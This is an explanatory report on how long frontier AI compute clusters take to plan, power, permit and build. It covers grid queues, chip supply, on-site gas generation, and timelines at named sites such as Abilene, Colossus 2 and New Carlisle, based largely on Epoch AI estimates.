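# Lead times from planning to operating frontier AI compute clusters

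## What does the lead time of a training cluster measure?

A frontier training cluster is a linked set of AI chips large enough to train models at the leading edge, which today means hundreds of thousands of chips or more. Its lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it is running. During that time, a group of companies has to raise money, find land, get permits, secure electricity, order chips, put up buildings and get everything working together. Lead times affect how soon spending on clusters produces computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend roughly $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP.

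Published figures rarely follow this definition and instead start and end at whichever events someone could observe. The lead time for one well-documented site in Abilene, Texas, was sixteen months or almost five years, depending on which events mark the start and end.

### From rented chips to gigawatt sites

Until a few years ago, a developer near the frontier did not need its own cluster. Cloud companies rent out hundreds or low thousands of chips for weeks or months. That is enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), roughly the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, according to Epoch AI's essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, September 2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, produces most of the public data on large clusters.

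ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In September 2024, Colossus 1, the Memphis cluster of xAI (now SpaceXAI), set a record with 100,000 of the newer H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has since doubled about every seven months.

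Chips differ too much for a simple count to be useful, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a site's theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch AI puts the largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 1.475 million H100e. This measure of hardware indicates little about useful work, because training runs reach only part of the peak speed. Edelman and Ho assume 30 percent in a worked example.

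The other common measure is electrical power, a term often used for both IT power, which is the capacity for the computing hardware alone, and facility power, which adds cooling and electrical losses. To convert IT power to facility power, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A "one-gigawatt data center" may therefore have a gigawatt of computing hardware, or only about 700 to 830 megawatts (MW). The Abilene campus, which its builder describes as 1.2 gigawatts (GW), has 824 MW of IT power. Most such figures are estimates based on permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts about 80 percent of them within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

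Cost estimates also depend on which power a gigawatt refers to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Server power covers only the AI servers, and IT power is about 14 percent higher. Epoch AI's current figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power is therefore nearly the same estimate, based on a different measure of power. The Information reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has given figures as high as $50 billion per gigawatt. By Epoch AI's numbers, servers and networking make up about two thirds of the cost, so developers have good reason to avoid receiving chips long before the electricity is available.

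### The steps and who takes them

The company that trains the models seldom builds the data center. At Abilene, Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, and Crusoe leases land from it and builds the data centers, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*, a directory entry. AEP Texas is the utility. Oracle, the cloud company, owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

In principle, commitment and financing come first, but the order can vary. The developer commits to renting capacity for years, and lenders advance money against that commitment. They do so because data center investments have outgrown what companies can pay for from their own balance sheets, according to the IEA (International Energy Agency). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. Before construction, project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to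 build 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Investors committed another $34.5 billion for the chips, and they release the money in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives. At Abilene, construction came before the funding announcement. Crusoe broke ground in June 2024 and announced a $3.4 billion joint venture to fund the project only that October (Crusoe, 2024).

The next stage covers the site and its permits. The builder, or a landowner before the builder is involved, applies to local authorities for building, water and air-quality permits. Even a site on grid power normally needs an air-quality permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute. Zoning can add public hearings and long comment periods. Atlanta requires a special-use permit for every new data center proposal, according to *Data Center Site Selection and Development in the Age of AI* from NAIOP, a trade association for commercial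 property.

To get electricity, the customer applies to the utility and enters interconnection, which ESIG's *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026) defines as the technical studies, legal agreements and procedural requirements for connecting a new facility. *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* lists the usual sequence: an application, a first screening, a study of the effects on the wider grid, a detailed facilities study, a signed agreement, then construction and commissioning. The facilities study produces the engineering design for any grid upgrades, with costs and a schedule. The customer doesn't have to decide whether to sign until that study is complete, and in many cases must then post a large deposit or other security, as RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection* explains. Some sites also generate their own electricity, known as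 behind-the-meter power, mostly from gas.

The chips' future owner orders them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia, Google or Amazon designs the chip, TSMC in Taiwan makes it, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that TSMC packages with it. Meanwhile, the builder clears land, puts up the building shells and installs power and cooling equipment. About 3,000 people were on site at Abilene each day in May 2025, according to Crusoe (2025).

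After the roof is finished, workers still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network before the developer can start its first training run. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this work by default. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and the first building was in full operation around late September.

### The critical path

Many of these steps can run at the same time. A builder can seek permits before the funding is complete, the utility can study the connection while crews pour concrete, and the chip order can go out at any point. But crews cannot put up a building without land and permits, and nobody can test a cluster without a building, chips and power. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, determines the finishing date.

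In an invented example, a developer applies for permits, orders chips and requests a grid connection on the same day. Permits take 6 months and construction then takes 12, so the building is ready after 18 months. The chips arrive after 10 months, and the grid connection is ready after 30. Installation and testing need the building, the chips and the grid connection, so they start after 30 months and take another 4. The cluster therefore runs after 34 months. Adding up all the durations would give 62 months, which is wrong because most of them overlap.

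If the builder finishes the shell in 6 months instead of 12, the cluster still runs in month 34. The developer could wait until month 20 to order its chips without delaying the cluster. But if the developer installs gas turbines that deliver power in month 12, the grid is no longer on the critical path. The building is then finished last, and the cluster runs in month 22. From then on, every month saved on permits or construction shortens the lead time.

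A long wait for one input therefore need not mean a long lead time for the cluster, and very fast construction may not shorten it at all. In real projects, as in the invented one, one step can take much longer than another. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that grid connections take 4 to 10 years in many regions, while planning and building an AI data center takes two to three years.

### Six clocks

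Published lead times come from at least six different clocks.

| Clock | Starts with | Stops with |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to operation | The commitment to build | The cluster running |
| Request to power | The application for electricity | The site able to draw it |
| Order to delivery | The purchase order | Chips or equipment on site |
| Groundbreaking to first operation | Land clearing | The first building in use |
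| Groundbreaking to one gigawatt | Land clearing | 1 GW of facility power |
| Model plan to deployment | The plan for a new AI model | The model in users' hands |

Strictly speaking, lead time runs from decision to operation. Utilities and grid operators measure "time to power", which runs from the request for power to its delivery. *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), published by ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, follows a project from the request to energization and states that a customer may be unable to energize its full load on the date it requested. Time to power can therefore have two end points, one for the first megawatts and one for the rest. The time from order to delivery covers only a single input, which may not be on the critical path.

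Epoch AI measures build times from groundbreaking because satellite images can show when land was cleared but not when the owner decided to build. Its figures therefore leave out everything before groundbreaking, including any time the owner spent finding the site, getting early permits and waiting for the utility.

Edelman and Ho define lead time much more broadly, from the planning of a project to build a new AI model until the model's deployment. They chose this span because they want to know how long investors wait to see whether their money has paid off. It includes the training run, which can reasonably last up to about nine months; Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer. Edelman and Ho concede that the term is "tricky" to define more precisely. For a chip factory, they start counting when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for it, and stop somewhere between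 the first chips and full production. Their numbers leave out the months of training that their definition includes. The half-year they give for buying chips is mostly a delivery time, and their evidence on data centers consists largely of construction times.

### When does a project start?

Abilene shows how hard it can be to date the decision to build a cluster. In December 2021 Lancium signed a $2.4 billion development deal with the city and the surrounding county for a campus focused on bitcoin mining, which would start at 200 MW and could grow beyond 1 GW, CoinDesk (2021) reported. In July 2024 Crusoe announced an AI data center there, also starting at 200 MW, with plans to expand to 1.2 GW, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center* (2024). Construction had begun a month earlier, and the campus had had a 200 MW substation since 2022.

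The customers also changed. Oracle first planned to lease the site and pass it on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*. An expansion next door, originally for OpenAI and Oracle, has since gone to Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. Stargate, the OpenAI venture the site is now named after, was not announced until January 2025, and Crusoe started on six more buildings that March. One could reasonably date the decision to 2021 for Lancium, early 2024 for Crusoe, or early 2025 for the second phase.

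A company that takes over a prepared site can therefore have a much shorter lead time than the site itself. Anthropic's data center partners brought power connections, permits and completed interconnection work, and counting from Anthropic's own commitment leaves out the time these took. The resulting lead time is a fair measure of how fast one developer can expand while prepared sites last, but it understates how long the industry needs to produce more of them.

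### When is it finished?

Large sites open in phases. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024. The first building was fully operational about 16 months later, four buildings after 24 months, and all eight, by Epoch AI's estimate, after 29 months, at the start of November 2026. The last buildings took about 20 months from the second phase's groundbreaking. Counting from Lancium's deal in 2021, the full site took almost five years.

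Companies' wording adds to the confusion, since some mark the day a site starts drawing power and others mark the day the computing clusters come online. Crusoe called the two-building first phase "live" at the end of September 2025, but Epoch AI puts the second building's full operation in late December.

Which date matters depends on what the developer wants to run. The first building has about 127,000 H100e, more than the largest site in the world had a year before the building opened. Converge Digest's *Crusoe energizes Abilene data center online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 racks* reported that the campus was already supporting early training work when the first phase came online. A run that needed all of Abilene's roughly one million H100e would have had to wait for the eighth building, though users can also split the finished campus among many jobs. Epoch AI estimates 147 MW of facility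 power per building, so six buildings fall short of one gigawatt and eight exceed it. A lead time measured to one gigawatt therefore ended only when the last two buildings opened, 13 months after the first.

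## How long do chips, power and permits take?

### Chips

Chips usually arrive sooner than the power. Edelman and Ho allow half a year to buy them, which assumes that suppliers have chips to sell. But in late 2025 Nvidia had a reported order backlog of $500 billion, and SK Hynix had sold all the high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory in AI chips) it could make through 2026, according to *Ten things I'm thinking about AI part 2* (2025). At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion of IT hardware per gigawatt of server power, Nvidia's backlog would equip about 17 GW.

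Accelerators are made by joining processors to memory, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity delays accelerators even when fabs make more than enough processors.

New fabs take years to build and bring into production. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. The money is available, since Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts the cost of building fabs far below what buyers already pay for AI hardware. Until new fabs open, memory makers can divert output from other customers to AI. Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects this to cut smartphone shipments in 2026 from a projected 1.4 billion to 800 million, Longport reported in March.

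Once chips arrive, someone has to install and test them. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported a lag of about three months between delivery and use. It later reported a lag of weeks.

### Why grid queues form

Before a large customer connects, the grid operator adds the new load to a computer model of the network at peak demand. If a line or transformer overloads in the model, the utility has to upgrade it.

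Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) traces the backlog to a first-come, first-served queue that costs almost nothing to join. Developers apply before they have customers, and some apply for the same project in several places. Applicants have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will build now. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind project's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project had started operating. Slow queues also give developers more reason to hold several queue positions at once.

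In Texas, data centers' requests to connect to the grid totaled 143.5 GW in October 2025. By April 2026, the state's queue for all large loads had reached about 410 GW, nearly five times the Texas grid's record demand. Most of that load will never be built, but the grid operator can't know in advance which part.

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain began in 2025 to prioritize the projects most likely to go ahead, and that Germany and Texas followed in 2026. Grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and the Canadian province of Alberta have paused new applications.

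### How long the wait for power is

The usual figure for the wait for power at US data centers is an average of four years. That covers studies, the utility's equipment orders, construction and regulatory approval. The figure comes from the 2026 Global Data Center Outlook by JLL, a property services company, which Lovely cites in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026). In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months.

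Another common figure, a median of 55 months in 2023, is for power plants, which wait in a separate queue.

Lead times vary widely by region, which averages don't show. Song and colleagues give 2.5 years for Dallas, 5 for Atlanta and 7 for Virginia, and outside the United States, 7 years for London and Frankfurt and 10 for Amsterdam and Tokyo. They measure from planning to grid integration, so they may start counting earlier than JLL does.

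Lovely gives the seven-year figure for Northern Virginia as the average wait for a 100 MW connection, but Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* gives it as a maximum. The figure probably comes from Dominion Energy, the local utility. According to *Power and grid*, which cites an August 2024 Bloomberg story, Dominion disclosed that year that waits in Loudoun County had grown from about three years to between four and seven. Dominion said there was enough generation but too few high-voltage lines into the area.

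Utilities can also deliver power later than they promised. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that agree to deliver power in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they can't get transformers or breakers. Many of these utilities pay no penalty.

Much of the wait is for equipment and construction. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes its figure for transmission lines from the IEA. The longest turbine estimate comes from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, as reported in EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026).

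| Item | Lead time | Clock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 2–4 years | Order to delivery | Lovely |
| Transformer for a power plant | 3–4 years | Order to delivery | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Gas turbine | 3–4 years | Order to delivery | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Gas turbine | 6 years | Order to delivery | EconoTimes |
| Large, efficient gas plant for the grid | 4–6 years | Planning to operation | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
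| Transmission line | 4–8 years | Permits and construction | Qu and colleagues |

Turbines and power-plant transformers used to have lead times of about 18 months. Wood Mackenzie put turbine orders at 110 GW at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW. The three big makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, are expanding, and the Italian company Ansaldo has returned to the US market, as Patel reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026).

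### Permits

Air permits matter most for sites that generate their own electricity. US regulators count the tons of each pollutant a plant would emit if it ran at full output all year. A plant goes through a full federal review, with air-quality modeling and public comment, if that total exceeds 250 tons for any one pollutant, or 100 tons for the more efficient combined-cycle plants. A plant below these thresholds needs only a state or county permit. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives these thresholds.

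The law requires a decision on a full review within a year of a complete application, but nobody collects national data on how long decisions take. Holbrook and colleagues say an air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Developers therefore choose states partly for their rules. xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, where it could run "temporary" turbines for up to a year without an air permit. That exemption is now being challenged in federal court.

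Land-use approval is harder to predict because it depends on local politics. The group Data Center Watch counted at least 16 projects, worth $64 billion, that opposition had delayed or blocked, according to Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI-energy nexus*. Officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho have turned to moratoria, some adopted before any developer applied. By August 2026, opponents of such moratoria had challenged them in court as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review*. A developer facing a moratorium can wait for it to end or start again elsewhere, with a new place in the grid queue.

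The federal government has limited power over these delays. A July 2025 executive order tried to speed up federal permitting, but *The Real AI Bottleneck* notes that grid queues and local land-use disputes are mostly beyond the order's scope. Federal environmental review applies only where a project needs federal land, money or approval. In December 2025, federal regulators addressed the grid queue more directly by clearing a way for technology companies to connect data centers straight to power plants (AP News, 2025).

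### Gas on site

Developers mainly get around the grid queue by burning gas on site. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, developers in June 2026 were mostly asking for on-site power to start in 2027 or 2028, while grid connection dates were slipping toward 2030. On-site power would therefore save roughly two to three years if the plants start on time. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI sites, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026, but they expect on-site power to supply only about 3 GW of operating IT capacity by the end of 2026.

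Much of the speed comes from avoiding large turbines. Developers instead buy reciprocating engines, which work like car engines but are much larger, and fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have more than five hundred 4.25 MW engines, or over 2.1 GW of generation for 1.4 GW of IT capacity. The difference allows for cooling, losses and spare engines.

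Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid site costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. That adds about 13 percent to Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for the data center and its hardware. Holbrook and colleagues argue that the expense hardly matters when a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to models. That revenue figure is very high, but their argument would hold even if it were much lower.

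Money can still delay a project at the start. Lenders want a committed customer, the customer wants a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer that schedule without paying deposits on equipment. Later, the air permit, the gas pipeline and a shortage of skilled workers can each cause delays. Oracle's Project Jupiter, a 1.3 GW site in New Mexico, had delays with both its permit and its pipeline, and switched to fuel cells because they pollute less.

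An off-grid site also has no outside supply to fall back on. Enough spare generation for 99.99 percent uptime would be prohibitively expensive, so some developers accept less. Meta, for example, designs many of its AI data centers for 99 percent. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that off-grid projects now face local opposition and doubts about reliability. *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026) argues for speeding up grid connections instead, on the grounds that they are cleaner and more affordable. Many developers plan to use on-site gas plants until their grid connection arrives.

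### What is a year of delay worth?

In November 2026, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues tried to put speed and energy prices on the same scale in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. They modeled a site with 100,000 H100-type chips and a peak load of about 131 MW at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. At each location, they compared a grid connection, off-grid gas turbines, and two off-grid designs that use solar panels and batteries. One solar design converts the panels' direct current to alternating current, which the grid uses. The other uses direct current throughout, so it needs less equipment and loses less energy.

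The study added the value of the computing lost while the site waits for power to the cost of energy, using a rental price of $2.40 per chip per hour. For 100,000 chips, the lost computing is worth about $2.1 billion a year. A year's electricity for the same chips costs roughly $250 million at the study's price for direct-current solar in West Texas, $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, so each year of delay costs more than several years of electricity.

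The grid is generally cheapest on energy cost alone. When the cost of delay is included, direct-current solar is cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in the other 15 percent. These shares depend heavily on the assumed timelines, which are 24 months for solar, about four years for gas, and 2.5 to 5 years for the grid. If gas takes three years, solar's share falls to about 55 percent and gas is cheapest in about 35 percent of locations.

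The general point about delay is more convincing than the conclusion that solar comes out ahead. Newkirk and colleagues take their grid timelines from the queue for power plants, as a stand-in for the data center queue. Their gas option uses only turbines, while much of the industry is buying engines and fuel cells to avoid the wait for turbines. Some of the direct-current equipment isn't on the market yet, and the model assumes that land is easy to get, though solar sites need hundreds to thousands of acres. Counting the full rental price of chips as the cost of delay also fits a company whose chips are sitting idle better than one that can postpone its chip order and so loses only the profit.

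### Is power the bottleneck?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the most binding constraint on American computing capacity. In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, an essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

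Ostrovsky (2026) argues in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide, that a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too, because energy costs little compared with hardware. The company can buy gas generators or solar panels, or offer to cut its consumption when the grid is under strain. If data centers cut their consumption at peak times by a total of 0.25 percent of their annual use, the existing US grid could free up 76 GW. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

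The 75 GW of on-site orders support Epoch AI's side, since companies are paying for power that doesn't depend on the grid. But only 3 GW of IT capacity is running on such power, which shows how long it takes to turn an order into electricity. Even Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who expect the US grid to run out of spare capacity by 2027, forecast that the data center buildout will grow from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030, with well over half of new sites using their own power from 2028. If they are right, the grid will determine where and how companies build and will delay many sites, but it won't cap the total buildout.

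Dylan Patel now sees the main constraint moving from power and data centers to processors and memory, according to Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Off-grid generation may therefore not be enough to expand compute, because it doesn't relieve a memory shortage.

### A schedule for one gigawatt

Suppose a developer decides to build a site with 1 GW of facility power and applies for permits and electricity the same day. Air and land-use permits take 12 months. The building shells take another 24 months, the upper end of Lovely's range for the United States. Chips arrive six months after the order. Fitting out, installation and testing take five months, close to Epoch AI's default of 150 days. For simplicity, this last stage starts only when the shells, chips and power are all ready.

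The schedule uses JLL's average of 48 months for the grid connection. For on-site gas, it assumes the engines and pipeline are ready 12 months after the air permit, which fits the dates developers are requesting.

| Step | Grid connection | On-site gas engines |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Months 0–12 | Months 0–12 |
| Building shells | Months 12–36 | Months 12–36 |
| Power ready | Month 48 | Month 24 |
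| Chips on order | Months 42–48 | Months 30–36 |
| Fitting out, installation and testing | Months 48–53 | Months 36–41 |
| Cluster running | Month 53 | Month 41 |

If the cluster uses a grid connection, the utility determines when it can start operating, and the building shells stand empty for a year. Using gas brings power two years earlier, but the schedule then depends on permits and construction. The cluster starts only one year earlier because the buildings aren't ready when the power arrives.

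How much time gas saves depends on the location. In Dallas, where the wait for grid power is 2.5 years, the grid is ready before the buildings, so gas saves no time. In Northern Virginia, where the wait is seven years, gas saves four years. A gigawatt request may also take longer than average, especially if it needs a new transmission line.

The choice of generator matters just as much. Newkirk and colleagues allow about four years for a new turbine plant, based on the fastest delivery any manufacturer has reported. The plant would be ready in month 48, no sooner than the average grid connection.

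The engines would cost around $4 billion for the 700 to 830 MW of IT capacity on a site this size. By the study's ratio of chips to power, the site would hold about 760,000 H100s, with a rental value of $16 billion a year before subtracting the cost of the chips. The gas schedule can absorb a one-year pipeline delay without moving the finish date, but a two-year delay would push the finish to month 53, the same as with the grid.

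## How long have the largest sites taken to build?

The gigawatt schedule above takes 29 months from groundbreaking with gas engines and 41 months with a grid connection. Only three known sites have passed 1 GW of facility power, and they took about 16, 25 and 29 months from the start of land clearing. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW by July 2026, and two of them did.

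### How Epoch AI dates a site

For each site, Epoch AI records when land clearing starts, when the first building starts operating, and when the whole campus reaches 1 GW of facility power. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, clouds permitting, so the start of clearing is fairly easy to date. High-resolution images are rarer, and none of them show the inside of a building. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if power or cooling equipment is still missing.

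Estimated dates can be rough, as they are for New Carlisle, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates October 2026 for the two newest buildings. It assumes that workers finished the roofs in January 2026, then adds the usual five months and four more because the cooling units looked incomplete.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its operating dates are off by six months or less in 80 percent of cases. It gives a margin of three months for record-setting sites, which it researches more closely.

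Estimates of when a site reached a given capacity can also be revised later. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as the world's largest from late May, with 760,000 H100e. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 419,000 at that date. Meta houses many of the chips there in weatherproof tents, and infrared drone footage from August showed only 4 of the 18 tents running, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*.

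### The fast sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI put the time from groundbreaking to 1 GW at 1 to 3.6 years. The 1-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, and the company missed it. A year later, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave a typical build time of 2.1 years.

xAI's two Memphis sites are the fastest of the large ones, and both began with a building that already stood there. For Colossus 1 it was a closed Electrolux factory. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* repeats the famous figure of 122 days, for what it describes as a 300 MW facility. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* has nearly the same duration, 131 days from the first roadwork in April 2024 to 100,000 H100e that September, but for a much smaller facility. The site then had 139 MW of IT power, which is less than a fifth of a gigawatt even with cooling included. It doubled to 278 MW the following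 February.

According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, utilities told xAI that power would take years, so the company brought in mobile gas generators. Aerial photos showed 35 turbines at the peak, though the original permit covered 15. xAI removed many of them once the site's substations could supply grid power.

xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025 and installed about 200 MW of cooling within six months, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. SemiAnalysis compared this with about 15 months for sites built by companies such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports. The comparison somewhat overstates xAI's speed, because a cluster needs more than cooling to run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* found that the turbines were only partly connected in September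 and dates the first cluster to mid-October, almost eight months after land clearing began, which is still half the time the first building at Abilene took.

Colossus 2 got its power from a former Duke Energy site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which xAI bought in mid-2025 to avoid local resistance to turbines in Memphis. Under Mississippi's one-year permit exemption, xAI had 18 temporary turbines there in the summer of 2025 and about 59 by mid-May 2026, with 1.3 GW of capacity. At that point, Colossus 2 had no utility power.

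This speed has left the site open to legal challenges. In March 2026 Mississippi's regulator approved 41 permanent generators, but environmental lawyers appealed, and by mid-May xAI had installed none of the generators. When the NAACP, a civil rights organization, asked a court for an emergency order to shut down the temporary turbines, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

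Few developers could copy the method at the same scale. Cleanview reports that xAI's commitments make up 67 percent of the order book at Solaris, its main turbine rental partner. Empty million-square-foot warehouses near disused power plants are also uncommon.

New Carlisle is a better model for building on bare land. Amazon started clearing the site in February 2024 and had seven buildings running 16 months later and sixteen by March 2026. It used one of its standard designs, which cools the chips with outside air and needs no separate cooling plant. This design probably saved time, though it suits Amazon's own chips better than denser hardware.

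### The slow sites

The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin took 33 months, from July 2023 to April 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Microsoft paused the second phase in January 2025. Microsoft later regraded the land for nine buildings of a new design. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the whole site to be operating by September 2027, but its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts completion in May 2028. The projected computing capacity has barely changed, from about 5 million H100 equivalents to 4.5 million. Microsoft seems to have chosen much of this delay, so it is weak evidence that a site of this size has to take so long.

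Meta announced its Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana in December 2024 and started clearing land the same month. Three buildings looked complete 21 months later, in September 2026, but they still lack power. Epoch AI (*Meta Hyperion*, updated in late November 2026) expects none of them to operate until the end of 2028, when the utility, Entergy, plans to finish two gas plants next to the campus. The finished buildings could stand idle for more than two years. A year earlier, Epoch AI had expected the first phase in January 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta and Entergy now plan ten gas plants for the campus, with 7.5 GW of capacity, which would enlarge Louisiana's grid by more than 30 percent.

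Prometheus has the same problem on a smaller scale. Meta can put up a tent in months, but twelve tents in the northern part of the campus looked finished in August 2026 and had no power. Six were waiting for a 200 MW gas plant due that autumn. The other six depend on a plant that Epoch AI doesn't expect until the third quarter of 2028.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast was for facility power, while its site pages give IT power. To compare them, the table below converts IT power to facility power using both of Epoch AI's default ratios, except at Abilene, where it uses Epoch AI's estimate for each building. The choice of ratio changes the date only for Prometheus. The figures for the Atlanta site, in Fayetteville, Georgia, come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

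| Site | Land clearing | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Delay | Build time to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | Jan 2026 | Mar 2026 | 2 months | 25 months |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | 4 months | 16 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 2023 | Mar 2026 | No (760–890 MW) | – | – |
| Prometheus | Apr 2022 | May 2026 | No (expected Jan–July 2027) | 8–14 months | 57–63 months |
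| Abilene | May 2024 | July 2026 | Nov 2026 (estimate) | 4 months | 29 months |

A delay of two to four months is close to Epoch AI's margin of error, so any one of these delays could be noise. But no site was early. If the sites were independent and equally likely to be early or late, the chance of all five misses being late would be 1 in 32. The sites aren't fully independent, because they compete for the same equipment and workers, but the forecasts still look optimistic.

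Colossus 2 was well behind schedule in April 2026, two months after its forecast date, with 556,000 H100e and less than 700 MW of facility power. That June, Epoch AI projected 1.1 million H100e for the start of July, and the site reached that capacity about two weeks early. At Abilene, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operating in mid-April. Days later, an Oracle post implied that only two were operating, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the resulting delay of the last two buildings from July to November.

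Size partly explains the other two misses. Epoch AI had called the Atlanta site a borderline case from the start, and it now estimates that Microsoft's four buildings there total less than a gigawatt. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but their tenant is unknown. At Prometheus, Epoch AI stopped counting six buildings in April 2026, after an industry expert said that five of them were ordinary production data centers. The forecast was therefore for a larger cluster than Epoch AI now tracks, and the delay in the table reflects both slow construction and a changed definition of the cluster.

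### Do larger sites take longer?

Build time depends on the milestone used. The next table lists the eight sites by planned size, with months counted from the start of construction in Epoch AI's data.

| Site | Planned IT power | Months to first operation | Months to full planned power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 4 | 15 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 30 | 38 |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 16 | 29 |
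| Prometheus | 1,022 MW | 42 | 75 (forecast) |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 8 | 24 (forecast) |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 16 | 49 (forecast) |
| Hyperion | 2,064 MW | 48 (forecast) | 60 (forecast) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 33 | 58 (forecast) |

A site's planned size is a poor predictor of when its first building opens. Abilene and New Carlisle both took 16 months, though the plan for New Carlisle is more than twice as large. New Carlisle also reached its first gigawatt sooner. Larger sites do tend to take longer to reach full capacity, partly because developers add buildings in phases and a bigger site has more of them. The three sites of around 2 GW need four to five years. Colossus 2 and Prometheus don't fit this pattern. Five of the eight completion dates are still forecasts.

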